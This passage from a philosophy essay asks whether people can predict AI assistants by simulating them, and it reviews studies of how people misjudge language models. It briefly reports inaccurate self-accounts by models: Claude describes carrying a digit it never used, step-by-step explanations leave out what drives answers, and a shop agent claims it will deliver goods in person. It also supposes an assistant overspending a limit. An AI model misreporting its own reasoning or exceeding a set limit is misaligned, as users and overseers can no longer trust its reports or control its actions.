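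Goldman's hybrid is even harder to combine with eliminativism. His simulators adopt beliefs and desires in imagination, and Thomas notes that standard accounts appeal to real beliefs and desires to explain how imagination can be about anything. If there were no real beliefs or desires, simulators would have nothing to imitate, and Goldman's account of simulation would be false too. Thomas tries to avoid this dependence by explaining imagination in terms of perceptual activity. An eliminativist who accepted simulation theory would need either an explanation of that kind, which still treats imagination as real, or a description of off-line use that mentions only brain processes.

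## Does the protection from refutation fail when the target is an AI system?

Hana can use her own mind as a model of Victor's because human minds work in much the same way. Barker's guarantee, that a simulator can't be radically wrong about how other people think, depends on the same similarity. It doesn't extend to nonhuman targets such as language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many people now have to predict what these systems will do every day.

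As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), developers first train such a model to predict the next word well in a vast amount of text. They then usually train it further to give answers that people, or other AI systems, rate highly. Neither phase requires the model to reach its answers the way a person would.

Suppose that Nadia runs a small travel agency and has an assistant built on a language model, which can search timetables and buy tickets. A customer has to be in Leeds by noon, and the railway has cancelled his direct train. Nadia wonders what the assistant will do, and asks herself what she would do in its place. There is an argument that simulation no longer protects her from relying on a false theory:

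1. Simulation protects a mindreader from relying on a false theory of minds only where she and the target share the process on which her prediction depends.
2. Nobody knows whether an AI system shares that process with her.
3. She must therefore base her prediction on assumptions about how the system differs from her.
4. Those assumptions are empirical claims, and they may be false.
5. So when the target is an AI system, simulation doesn't protect her from relying on a false theory.

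The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and influential defence of something like the second premise in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He granted that consulting our own brains works well for predicting other people, but warned that "anthropomorphism is flypaper for unwary scientists" when they study anything else that steers towards particular results. His example was William Paley, the eighteenth-century theologian who inferred a designer from the complexity of living things. Natural selection had produced that complexity, and it has no mind to simulate. Yudkowsky's warning, written long before ChatGPT, shows that we can't assume AI systems are like us. That is enough for the second premise, which doesn't require showing that they are unlike us.

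Someone might reject that premise by arguing that language models become similar enough to us to simulate because they learn from human writing. Learning from human writing is part of what Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, means by calling AI systems built "in our image". But whether this makes them similar enough is an empirical question, since a system might learn to predict what people write without coming to think as they do.

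The fourth premise seems right, because assumptions that emphasise the differences can be as wrong as those that ignore them. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of AI, argues that AIs work "neither like humans nor like runaway lawnmowers". If that is right, Nadia can't avoid error just by assuming that her assistant will follow instructions literally, as a simple machine would.

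The weak point is the step from the second premise to the third. A simulation can succeed because two minds are alike, whether or not anybody knows that they are. If the assistant happens to plan journeys as Nadia does, she can predict its plans without assuming anything about it. Her ignorance doesn't force her to use a theory, but it leaves her no good reason to trust an uncorrected simulation. The conclusion should therefore be the more modest one that nobody can yet say where simulation gives protection when the target is an AI system. We also have to ask about each process separately, since a system might share some of ours and not others.

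### Which parts of the two hybrids still work?

Mirroring is the least likely to work on an AI system. A language model has no face, and if developers give it one, it makes the expressions they designed it to make. Yudkowsky mentions Agent Smith, an artificial intelligence in the film *The Matrix*, who shows his disgust with humanity through the same facial expression that humans everywhere use. Viewers can mirror that disgust because a human actor is imitating it. If Nadia's assistant had an animated face that wrinkled its nose, she might feel a twinge of disgust too, but she would have no reason to think that the assistant felt any.

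A distinction in Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) may explain why emotions are such a bad case. He calls some everyday mental concepts deep, because they apply only to states that particular mechanisms produce. People with aphantasia, for example, report little or no mental imagery, but they can judge accurately whether one shape is a rotated version of another. We say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have a strange kind of it. Shevlin thinks that pain and emotion are probably deep, while belief and desire are shallow, meaning that we attribute them mainly because of how someone behaves, whatever goes on inside. Mirroring leads us to attribute emotions and sensations, which are the states that a well-behaved machine is most likely to lack. We also can't choose to stop mirroring. Shevlin points out that some companion apps use emotive language and other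 devices designed to trigger social reflexes, which users must keep resisting.

Predictions of inference do much better. Suppose the assistant has the cancellation notice and a timetable listing a 9.15 train that reaches Leeds at 11.40 with one change. Nadia works out that the customer can still arrive in time, and expects the assistant to work it out too. On both hybrid accounts she uses her own reasoning here, and she can be right even if the assistant reaches that conclusion by a very different process.

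A simpler system shows how this can happen. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do sums of the kind we do on a clock face, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Goldstein and Levinstein recount that the network first memorised answers and then developed a general method, which treats numbers as angles and combines waves. People don't count hours this way, but a person who counts in the usual way will still predict the network's answers correctly.

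But inference fails as a guide when the system reasons better than the simulator. Mira could predict Leo by calculating less far ahead than she normally would, but she can't calculate far enough ahead to predict a strong chess program. Reducing one's own effort corrects only for weaker targets, and many people now use AI systems because the systems are better at something than they are.

Planning is a similar case. Goldstein and Levinstein describe software-writing agents that divide a task into smaller goals, test their work, retry when something fails, and often write out a plan and follow it. Nadia can use her own planner to find a route to Leeds, but she has to know which actions the assistant can take. It may be unable to phone the station, or able to compare every fare in the country in a few seconds. She also has to know whether it will buy the ticket at once or ask her first, which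 she can't work out by planning the journey.

Desire detection needs the most correction, because the stored information it relies on is about people. If Victor says that he would love to help, his words are some evidence that he wants to. The assistant may say the same, but Shevlin observes that we should expect a system trained on human writing to talk about inner states whether or not it has them. Sometimes such talk is plainly false. When Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its offices, the model said that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

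Nadia has an advantage in that she gave the assistant its goal, which was to get the customer to Leeds by noon for no more than £80. But she doesn't know what it will do if the only suitable ticket costs £95. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, an agent's behaviour depends all at once on its original training, its later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them. Goldman's simulator has the same problem as Nichols and Stich's, since she can't adopt the right pretend desires until she knows which goal the assistant will act on.

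The remaining default is to attribute one's own beliefs. Nadia can safely assume that the assistant has the information that trains stop at stations and that people dislike missing appointments, but the exceptions are unlike the ones she is used to. Ruth worked out what Owen didn't know from where he had been all week. Nadia's assistant has only what it absorbed in training, the text in its current session, and perhaps notes from earlier ones. If she told it yesterday that the customer uses a wheelchair, it may have no record of that today, though she would expect a human assistant to remember. It may also have information she lacks, such as which stations on the route have no lift. Although she can remove her own beliefs from a simulation, she can't add one when she has no idea what it is. To find the exceptions, she needs information about software, and her knowledge of what people see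 and remember is of little use.

### Infants, animals and people with unusual minds

Mindreaders needed difference assumptions long before anyone built a language model. Parents can't predict what a baby will do by imagining themselves in the baby's place, and a dog's owner has to learn what a smell means to a dog. Even adults may not all draw inferences in the same way. Shevlin mentions the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a close relative. People with this delusion often hold the belief firmly without fitting their other beliefs to it, for example by explaining who made the switch and why. If we simulated them by giving ourselves the belief and reasoning as usual, we would predict far more conclusions than they draw.

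For many predictions, the argument's premises would be just as plausible if we replaced "an AI system" with "an infant", "a dog" or "a person with the Capgras delusion". So either simulation never gave the protection that its defenders claimed, or it gave it only for the steps at which the simulator and target are alike. On the second view, which is more reasonable, AI systems differ only in degree from targets such as Betty and the dog. They are less like the simulator than those targets are, but more like it than Dennett's suspension bridge is.

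This objection is right about corrections. A language model needs more of them than Betty does, and probably different ones, but it doesn't need a new kind of mindreading. The important difference is that we have background reasons to leave some steps uncorrected when we simulate an infant or a dog. An infant has a human brain and will grow into someone we can simulate more easily. A dog shares a long evolutionary history with us, which gives us some reason to think its fear resembles ours. We have no comparable reason with Nadia's assistant, so we have to test each part of the simulation before we trust it.

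Our knowledge of which abilities go together is also less useful with AI systems. A person who could plan a complicated journey across several railway companies would normally remember the customer the next day, but an assistant that can plan the journey may not. Even someone who has met many kinds of people has to learn again which strengths and weaknesses go together in AI systems.

### Does it matter what carries out the reasoning?

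Heal's view of simulation suggests the more ambitious reply that rational thought can be simulated whatever carries it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her 1998 claim that it is "an a priori truth" that simulation has a substantial role in understanding others. If she is right, we don't have to wait for scientists to compare mechanisms.

She had already argued, in 1994, that simulation doesn't require a shared mechanism. Suppose each of us had two mechanisms for making decisions, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones, and both followed the same logical principles. If we used the second to work out what a friend would decide, we would surely still be simulating him. The encyclopedia entry resists this conclusion, partly on the grounds that our intuitions about such a case are unclear. But it also distinguishes a process from the physical mechanism that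 carries it out, and accepts that a brain and a computer can both run the same process, such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

On Heal's view, Nadia's prediction about the 9.15 train requires only that the assistant's thoughts be about the same trains as hers and that the same reasons connect them. A thought experiment of Shevlin's lends this view some support. He imagines that we meet aliens who have industry, art and complex societies, but no counterparts of our emotions, moods or bodily sensations. We would need new concepts for much of their mental life. But it is harder to see how we could make sense of their actions without attributing some sort of beliefs and desires to them, and the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can interpret another being without doing so.

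Heal's reply is the best objection because it changes what "process" should mean in the first premise. Nanda's network doesn't count hours as we do, but that hardly matters if it gives the same answers to the same questions. Where a system reliably follows good reasons, we can predict its conclusions by following those reasons ourselves, without a theory of how it works.

Still, somebody has to find out where a system reliably follows good reasons. Ward notes that language models may change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt, the text that a user gives them. If the assistant chose a different train because Nadia had typed her request as a list, the list would be like Leo's hay-fever tablet, a cause of the choice but not a reason for it. Heal herself assigns such causes to theory. She also counted people's short cuts and analogies as rational, and a system could be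 reasonable while using different short cuts. Nadia can use Heal's argument to work out what the assistant should conclude from the timetable, but whether it will reach that conclusion is an empirical question.

Barker considered a related approach. Drawing on Dennett and Davidson, he suggested that we could treat the principles of folk psychology as a description of what counts as a rational agent, so that nothing could show them to be false. A mindreader would then pretend that her target met the description. Barker thought it would be difficult to explain behaviour this way, and Nadia's case supports this. If the assistant books a train that arrives at two o'clock, she can say that it didn't act as a rational agent with her instructions would, but she still doesn't know what went wrong, even though no theory of hers has been refuted.

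### Does the assistant have beliefs and desires at all?

So far Nadia has been asking how her assistant's beliefs and desires differ from hers. The assistant may not have any beliefs or desires, and philosophers disagree about what would settle whether it does.

Interpretationists, including Dennett, hold that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain enough of the complexity of its behaviour. On this view, if Nadia's simulations of the assistant keep succeeding, and nothing else explains its behaviour better, then her attributions are true. Ward prefers to use Dennett's stance as a working method, because it lets researchers describe AI systems in familiar terms without settling whether they really have mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also starts from everyday practice, and defends attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language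 models unless there is evidence against doing so. It advises more caution about consciousness, for which a system must meet stricter requirements. Shevlin similarly defends "minimal cognitive agents". He suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how readily a state responds to evidence and how widely it combines with other states in reasoning. A model could then have states that resemble beliefs in only some ways.

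Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. If they are right, Nadia could predict the assistant perfectly and still be wrong to say that it believes anything. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models meet the first half of this condition. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could tell from the model's internal activity which squares on the board held a black piece, a white piece or nothing.

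Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether such representations amount to beliefs. Their main worry is that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains all its different answers, and may not always say what it believes. Each reply would give Nadia a different difference assumption. On the first, she should predict the assistant from today's conversation alone, whereas on the second, what it told her last week is still evidence about what it wants.

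Some philosophers hope to answer this by examining a model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four criteria for counting such a state as a belief. These are, roughly, accuracy (the states tend to be true), coherence (they fit together logically), uniformity (they work the same way across different subjects) and use (they affect what the model does). Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods of matching a model's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should ground their interpretations in behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over whether these models have humanlike abilities to older disagreements about language and cognition. If they are right,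 further experiments on models may not be enough to settle these disputes.

This matters for the fourth premise because the assumptions it covers can't all be refuted in the same way. Nadia can test whether the assistant remembers yesterday's conversation by asking it about the wheelchair, but she has to decide what a desire is before she can test whether it has any.

### A theory of AI systems or a theory of minds?

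Suppose Nadia expected the assistant to keep within £80 whatever happened, but it spent £95 to get the customer there on time. Her assumption about how it treats her spending limits was false. At most, this refutes a small theory about one AI system, or about systems of that kind. It doesn't refute the platitude that people generally do what they think will get them what they want, or anything she believes about her customer.

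Even if she discovers that the assistant has no desires, this gives her no reason to doubt that she has desires herself, as with the wasp. She could extend the discovery to people only if she knew that their minds work like the assistant's, and the argument began from the premise that nobody knows this. That ignorance makes simulation risky, but it also means that a failed simulation is not evidence against human beliefs.

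Stich's 1983 account of belief makes it harder to separate the two theories. He argued that when we say what someone believes, we compare them with ourselves. To say that the assistant believes that the direct train isn't running is to say, roughly, that it is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say "The direct train isn't running." The states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to, and the context determines which of these matters most. Stich gave the example of Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss, who could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated but no longer knew whether he was dead. She had lost so many of the related beliefs that it seems wrong to say she still believed he had been assassinated.

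Nadia uses the assistant's likeness to her to predict what it believes. If Stich was right, she also claims a likeness whenever she says that it believes something. The more differences she has to correct for, the less clear it is that "believes that the direct train isn't running" describes the assistant at all. Stich concluded that a scientific psychology shouldn't rely on such descriptions, because they fit badly when the subject is very unlike the person using them.

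His account gives good reason to expect that some questions about what an AI system believes will have no definite answer. But it doesn't show that if a small theory fails, folk psychology fails too. Mrs T's case is not evidence that her neighbours lack beliefs about McKinley, and Victor is still as similar to Hana as he was before.

AI systems might still weaken one argument that humans have beliefs. As Shevlin recounts, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can predict people so well from their beliefs and desires because beliefs and desires really exist. If we could predict language models just as well this way, and they turned out to have neither, successful prediction would be weaker evidence that people have beliefs and desires.

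Fodor's defenders could answer that attributing beliefs to a language model can predict its behavior even if the model has none. We can predict a character in a play this way, although she doesn't exist, because a playwright who does have beliefs knew how such a person would behave. Perhaps the method works on language models because they recombine patterns from the writing of millions of people who had beliefs. Shevlin finds this explanation less convincing for today's assistants, which take in new information and cooperate with other agents while keeping a steady personality.

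## How well do people predict AI systems by projecting from themselves?

Nadia should test each part of her simulation before she relies on it, but few people do. Most form an impression from a handful of answers, and researchers have been measuring how often that impression is wrong. Many of their experiments used models that are now very old, such as GPT-3.5, which the first version of ChatGPT used. The results are good evidence of how people predict AI systems, but not of what current systems can do.

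### Starting from what we know best

Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*, explain it much as Epley had explained egocentric errors between people. We know more about ourselves, and about people in general, than about any other kind of agent, and we learned it earlier. That knowledge therefore comes to mind first when something nonhuman behaves in a puzzling way. We then adjust for how the thing differs from us, but the less we know about those differences, the less we adjust. People also anthropomorphise more when they are motivated by a strong need to predict or control something, or by a lack of human company.

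On this account, people who anthropomorphise are applying their ordinary default to a target with an unusual number of exceptions. The tendency should be strongest in someone who, roughly like Nadia, knows little about software and urgently needs to know what a piece of software will do. The account doesn't favour simulation over theory, though, because what comes to mind first may be Nadia's own reaction to a cancelled train or a generalisation about how travel agents behave.

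### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. In one example, people who see a model answer university physics questions expect it to manage elementary maths, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Respondents first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task.

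For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't revise their estimate. When they did, their revisions were regular enough for a small language model to predict from the wording of the two questions. The model predicted that people would revise 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after a right one.

Some revisions that would have been sensible for a person were wrong for a model. Respondents who saw Llama-2 correctly calculate an economic quantity from income and spending figures became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum of small whole numbers wrong. It also correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions in one question but not in another that was almost identical.

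Vafa and colleagues then asked which models suit people's expectations best. They scored each judgement as follows:

> score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. If α is 1, someone who is 90 per cent confident scores 0.9 when the model is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. If α is 99, wrong answers count 99 times as much, which suits someone who would use the model only if she were at least 99 per cent sure it would answer correctly. GPT-4 had the best average score of the eight models tested when α was 1 (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the worst when α was 99 (0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model).

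Vafa and colleagues conclude that the most capable models can lead people into false confidence. That may be right, but the gap between the best and worst scores at the strict setting is tiny. The values of b also came from the small language model, which was trained on judgements about unnamed systems, so no respondent had watched GPT-4 work and then misjudged it.

The appendix describes a smaller experiment that is better evidence of projection. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions, some from people and some from language models, without being told which were which, so they couldn't have corrected for the difference between the two. Their expectations fitted the people's later answers better than the models', so their usual way of generalising worked better for people.

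In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI system's different abilities to rise and fall together, and still expected this after seeing that they didn't. Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's on one task, researchers may expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) says that our intuitions about how AI behaviour generalises are "dramatically off the mark", but it says this to argue for new tests and doesn't measure the intuitions.

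### Do people expect AI to find hard what they find hard?

If a pupil can't add two fractions, her teacher will doubt that she can solve equations. If she fails at a very hard equation, the teacher learns much less about her ability. This reasoning depends on tasks having the same order of difficulty for everyone. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people apply the human order of difficulty to ChatGPT.

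Researchers took 414 multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. GPT-3.5 answered 82 per cent correctly and the adults 67 per cent, but GPT-3.5 got about a fifth wrong both among the questions people found easy and among those they found hard. Then 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do.

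For every ten percentage points harder a question was for people, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of answering correctly by about 6.5 points and their estimate of ChatGPT's chance by about 3.2. They gave ChatGPT about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest questions and 65 per cent on the hardest. Their estimates for ChatGPT were too high on the easy questions and too low on the hard ones.

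The slope for ChatGPT may be gentler because participants treated it as they would someone who was very good at maths, rather than because they partly corrected for its being a machine. Among the tenth of participants who had the highest opinion of the people they were judging, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope of 3.5, almost the same as for ChatGPT. If participants did treat ChatGPT this way, they corrected for its ability but still assumed that it found the same things difficult as people do. Mira could make a similar correction for a stronger human opponent.

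Dreyfuss and Raux represent projection with a weighted average, in which λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection):

> perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

Suppose that 70 per cent of people would get a question wrong, and that Nadia's assistant gets questions of that sort wrong 20 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.6, she will treat the question's difficulty as 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20, or 50 per cent. In their explanation, λ is the weight she gives to human difficulty, and it is higher when her information about the assistant is less reliable. This process differs from adjustment in steps, but both leave her estimate too close to the human starting point.

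Projection also affected how participants learned. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it succeeded on a hard question than on an easy one. This would be good reasoning about a person, but how hard humans found these questions was irrelevant to how GPT-3.5 performed on them.

The same bias can persist after a lot of practice. In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths question to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly in each of two sets, while people answered 78 per cent correctly in one set and 23 per cent in the other. At the end, participants chose whom to use for each set. For half of them, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing. For the other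 half, it was a "black box". In the first group, 34 per cent chose the AI for both sets, compared with 15 per cent in the second. The right choice was to divide the work, which 55 per cent of the first group and 73 per cent of the second did. This fits Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's account, since the name and the typing would have brought participants' knowledge of people to mind more readily.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions from a set of answers that people have checked. When Dewey misunderstands a question, it gives a sound answer to a different one. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to put the seat, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both replies are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers showed 905 parents useless replies of one kind or the other.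 Parents who saw the second kind of mistake lost more trust in Dewey, and 39 per cent of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the first kind. According to the podcast Colloquy, parents found Dewey's answers helpful 95 per cent of the time.

People seem to judge machine vision in the same way. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people used their own eyesight as a guide to what an AI could see and distrusted a detector that missed things they could easily see.

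A more recent experiment qualifies these findings. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The mistakes on simple diagrams did more to lower people's general opinion of AI's usefulness.

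Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy mistakes mattered less here because people want to know both whether a tool fails where they would expect and whether they can see clearly where it fails. People readily use calculators, for example, which are superhuman at sums and can't do anything else. In their experiment, the diagrams appeared in increasing or decreasing order of complexity, so participants could easily spot where the mistakes fell. If this explanation is right, people can accept an AI system that is very unlike them once they have learned its pattern of mistakes. They then rely on information about the system and no longer need to project from themselves.

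### How sure does the model seem?

When Victor explains something at length and without hesitation, Hana may reasonably take this as a sign that he knows the subject. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how well people can judge a language model from its explanations. The 301 participants read answers to exam and trivia questions, most of which were too hard for them to check, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

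The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. When one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The participants' confidence was higher for the right one only about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions.

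Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure". In cases where the wording happened to match the probability the model gave its answer, they were considerably better at judging whether the answer was right. However, their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, presumably because they often had no better answer to give when they thought the model was wrong.

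Steyvers and colleagues didn't have people write any of the explanations, so we can't say how much of the error comes from treating a model like a person. Participants might have been just as easily impressed by a confident explanation from a stranger. Still, they plausibly took fluency as a sign of knowledge, a habit that works better with people, because a person who knows nothing about a subject usually finds it hard to write a hundred fluent words about it and a language model doesn't.

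Projection would have served them better in predicting a model's confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a preregistered study which found that recent models are "like people, too sure they are right". They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. Nadia would do well to discount her assistant's confidence about a complicated fare, much as she would a colleague's. If she assumed instead that a computer must know exactly how reliable it is, assuming this difference would make her prediction worse.

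### The right answer by the wrong route

All these experiments compare people's expectations with a system's results. Someone can predict a result correctly and still be wrong about how the system reached it, as with Neel Nanda's network for clock arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found another example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a more readable stand-in for the model's internal steps, traced which steps influenced which, and checked their findings by altering the steps in the model itself.

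One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59. A person who learned addition at school adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9. The model worked along two paths at once:

1. On one path it estimated the size of the answer. It combined "about 36" with "about 60" and arrived at something near 92.
2. On the other it worked out only the last digit. It had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
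3. It then combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Nothing in this process corresponds to carrying the 1. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carrying. This is probably because it learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing them.

Other researchers have found similarly unfamiliar methods. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics based at MIT, describes work showing that language models represent numbers as positions on a helix and add them by rotation. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that places numbers on several circles and solves a small sum on each. For 6 + 8, it works out the remainders the answer leaves when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These remainders also fit 4 and 24, so the model needs more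 information to reach 14, just as Claude needed its rough estimate.

Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to add fares of £36 and £59. She does the sum herself and correctly predicts that it will answer £95. The formula for simulation errors compares only results, so the process mismatch is zero. But Nadia would be wrong to claim that the assistant had carried the 1, and the difference in method could matter if the assistant made a mistake. A person who forgets to carry would answer £85, while a system whose rough estimate was too high might answer £105, which forgetting to carry would not produce.

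Asking questions helped Eyal, Steffel and Epley's participants understand one another, but asking the assistant wouldn't help Nadia here. Its answer would describe the process she already expected, which would strengthen her mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites evidence that models' step-by-step explanations can leave out things that systematically affect their answers. People can also be wrong about their own reasoning, but when a person says she carried the 1 in a sum, she is usually right.

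### Difference assumptions that go out of date

Nadia might try to protect herself with a list of things that AI systems can't do. In March 2026, "AI systems can't learn a new game without instructions" would have looked like a very safe entry. The ARC Prize Foundation had just released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Anyone who predicted a model's performance by imagining her own would have been almost completely wrong, and this difference assumption would have corrected the error.

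By November, Nadia's assumption would have misled her. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Difference assumptions about people can also go out of date. Betty may learn to multiply, for example, but her teacher would notice that change in a single pupil. Nadia's assumption was about AI systems in general, and it failed because a new system appeared, so she could have kept making the old correction for months without any sign that it was wrong.

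The two November scores also show that an assumption about "the model" may be too coarse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of mindreading because she misunderstood the question, and a model may fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on the length of its output. Researchers also sometimes give human participants instructions and practice that they don't give the model. The book uses the term "anthropocentric bias" for dismissing an ability because a system doesn't show it in a recognisably human way. Astra's lower score is still valid despite its result on the adapted setup, and if Nadia's software resembles the standard setup, 70.3 per cent is the better guide to what she will get.

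Character is a harder case than ability. Suppose the developers of Nadia's assistant use conversations about homework to train it to admit its mistakes. We would expect a person who had learned honesty this way to also admit booking the wrong train. But Jack Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Someone who simulated Claude as a person with a stable character would see it behave well in one setting, add a pretend desire to be honest to her simulation, and wrongly keep that desire when predicting its behaviour in settings where the training had made no difference.

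People already expect too much consistency from one another, as Morton pointed out, so this error is an exaggerated form of a familiar one. It is also harder to correct than an error about arithmetic. To predict the assistant, Nadia would need to know which contexts its training had covered and which of them the model treats as alike, and even the developers may not know. She also can't safely assume that good behaviour never carries over, because Lindsey's claim is only about what often happens with present methods.

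### Can people learn the differences?

If projection fails because people lack information about AI systems, giving them that information should help. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 tends to fail on a set of exam questions, and found that people working with the model afterwards gave no more correct answers than before. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested the idea again in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

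Stringham and colleagues suspected that this was the wrong measure. A user may learn that she shouldn't trust the model on a question and still be unable to answer it herself, as happened to the participants in Steyvers's experiments. So Stringham's team used the same lessons but asked 20 people to predict whether the model would fail. Eighteen predicted better after the lesson, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone saw the same 20 questions both times and no group repeated the test without a lesson. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

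The average hides big differences between subjects. The table gives the share of correct predictions about the model's failures in four of them.

| Subject of the question | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues found that nearly all the subjects on which people improved were ones the lessons had mentioned. Where people got worse, they seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Hana would make the same kind of mistake if she wrongly counted Victor as thrifty. Someone who has had a lesson about AI systems still has to decide which of its generalisations applies to a given case.

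The lessons also have to change with the model. On a set of school maths problems, the researchers looked for types of problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. Users of GPT-4o would have less to learn, but the lesson would not warn them about the other errors, which make up almost nine-tenths of the total. If this holds for later models, their failures will be rarer and harder to describe in a lesson.

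*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes measuring abilities instead of listing failures. If we know that a high jumper clears any bar up to two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three, which we couldn't do if we knew only that she had cleared 85 per cent of her attempts. A profile would give a system's level on each of several abilities, and a user would compare those levels with what her task demands. This would be the AI counterpart of locating Victor in mind-space, and it would be a theory even in the narrow sense. It would work only if these abilities explain how a system behaves across different tasks, and if somebody kept the profile up to date.

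The black-box experiment suggests a simpler remedy. Dreyfuss and Raux removed the name and the typing effect, and participants then learned more from the same sort of feedback, without being taught where the AI was weak. Unlike Woo and Mitchell's participants, they had good reason to project less, because the AI's pattern of success differed from a person's. But this remedy depends on feedback, which participants received within moments of every decision. Nadia may not discover until noon that her customer is still on the platform.
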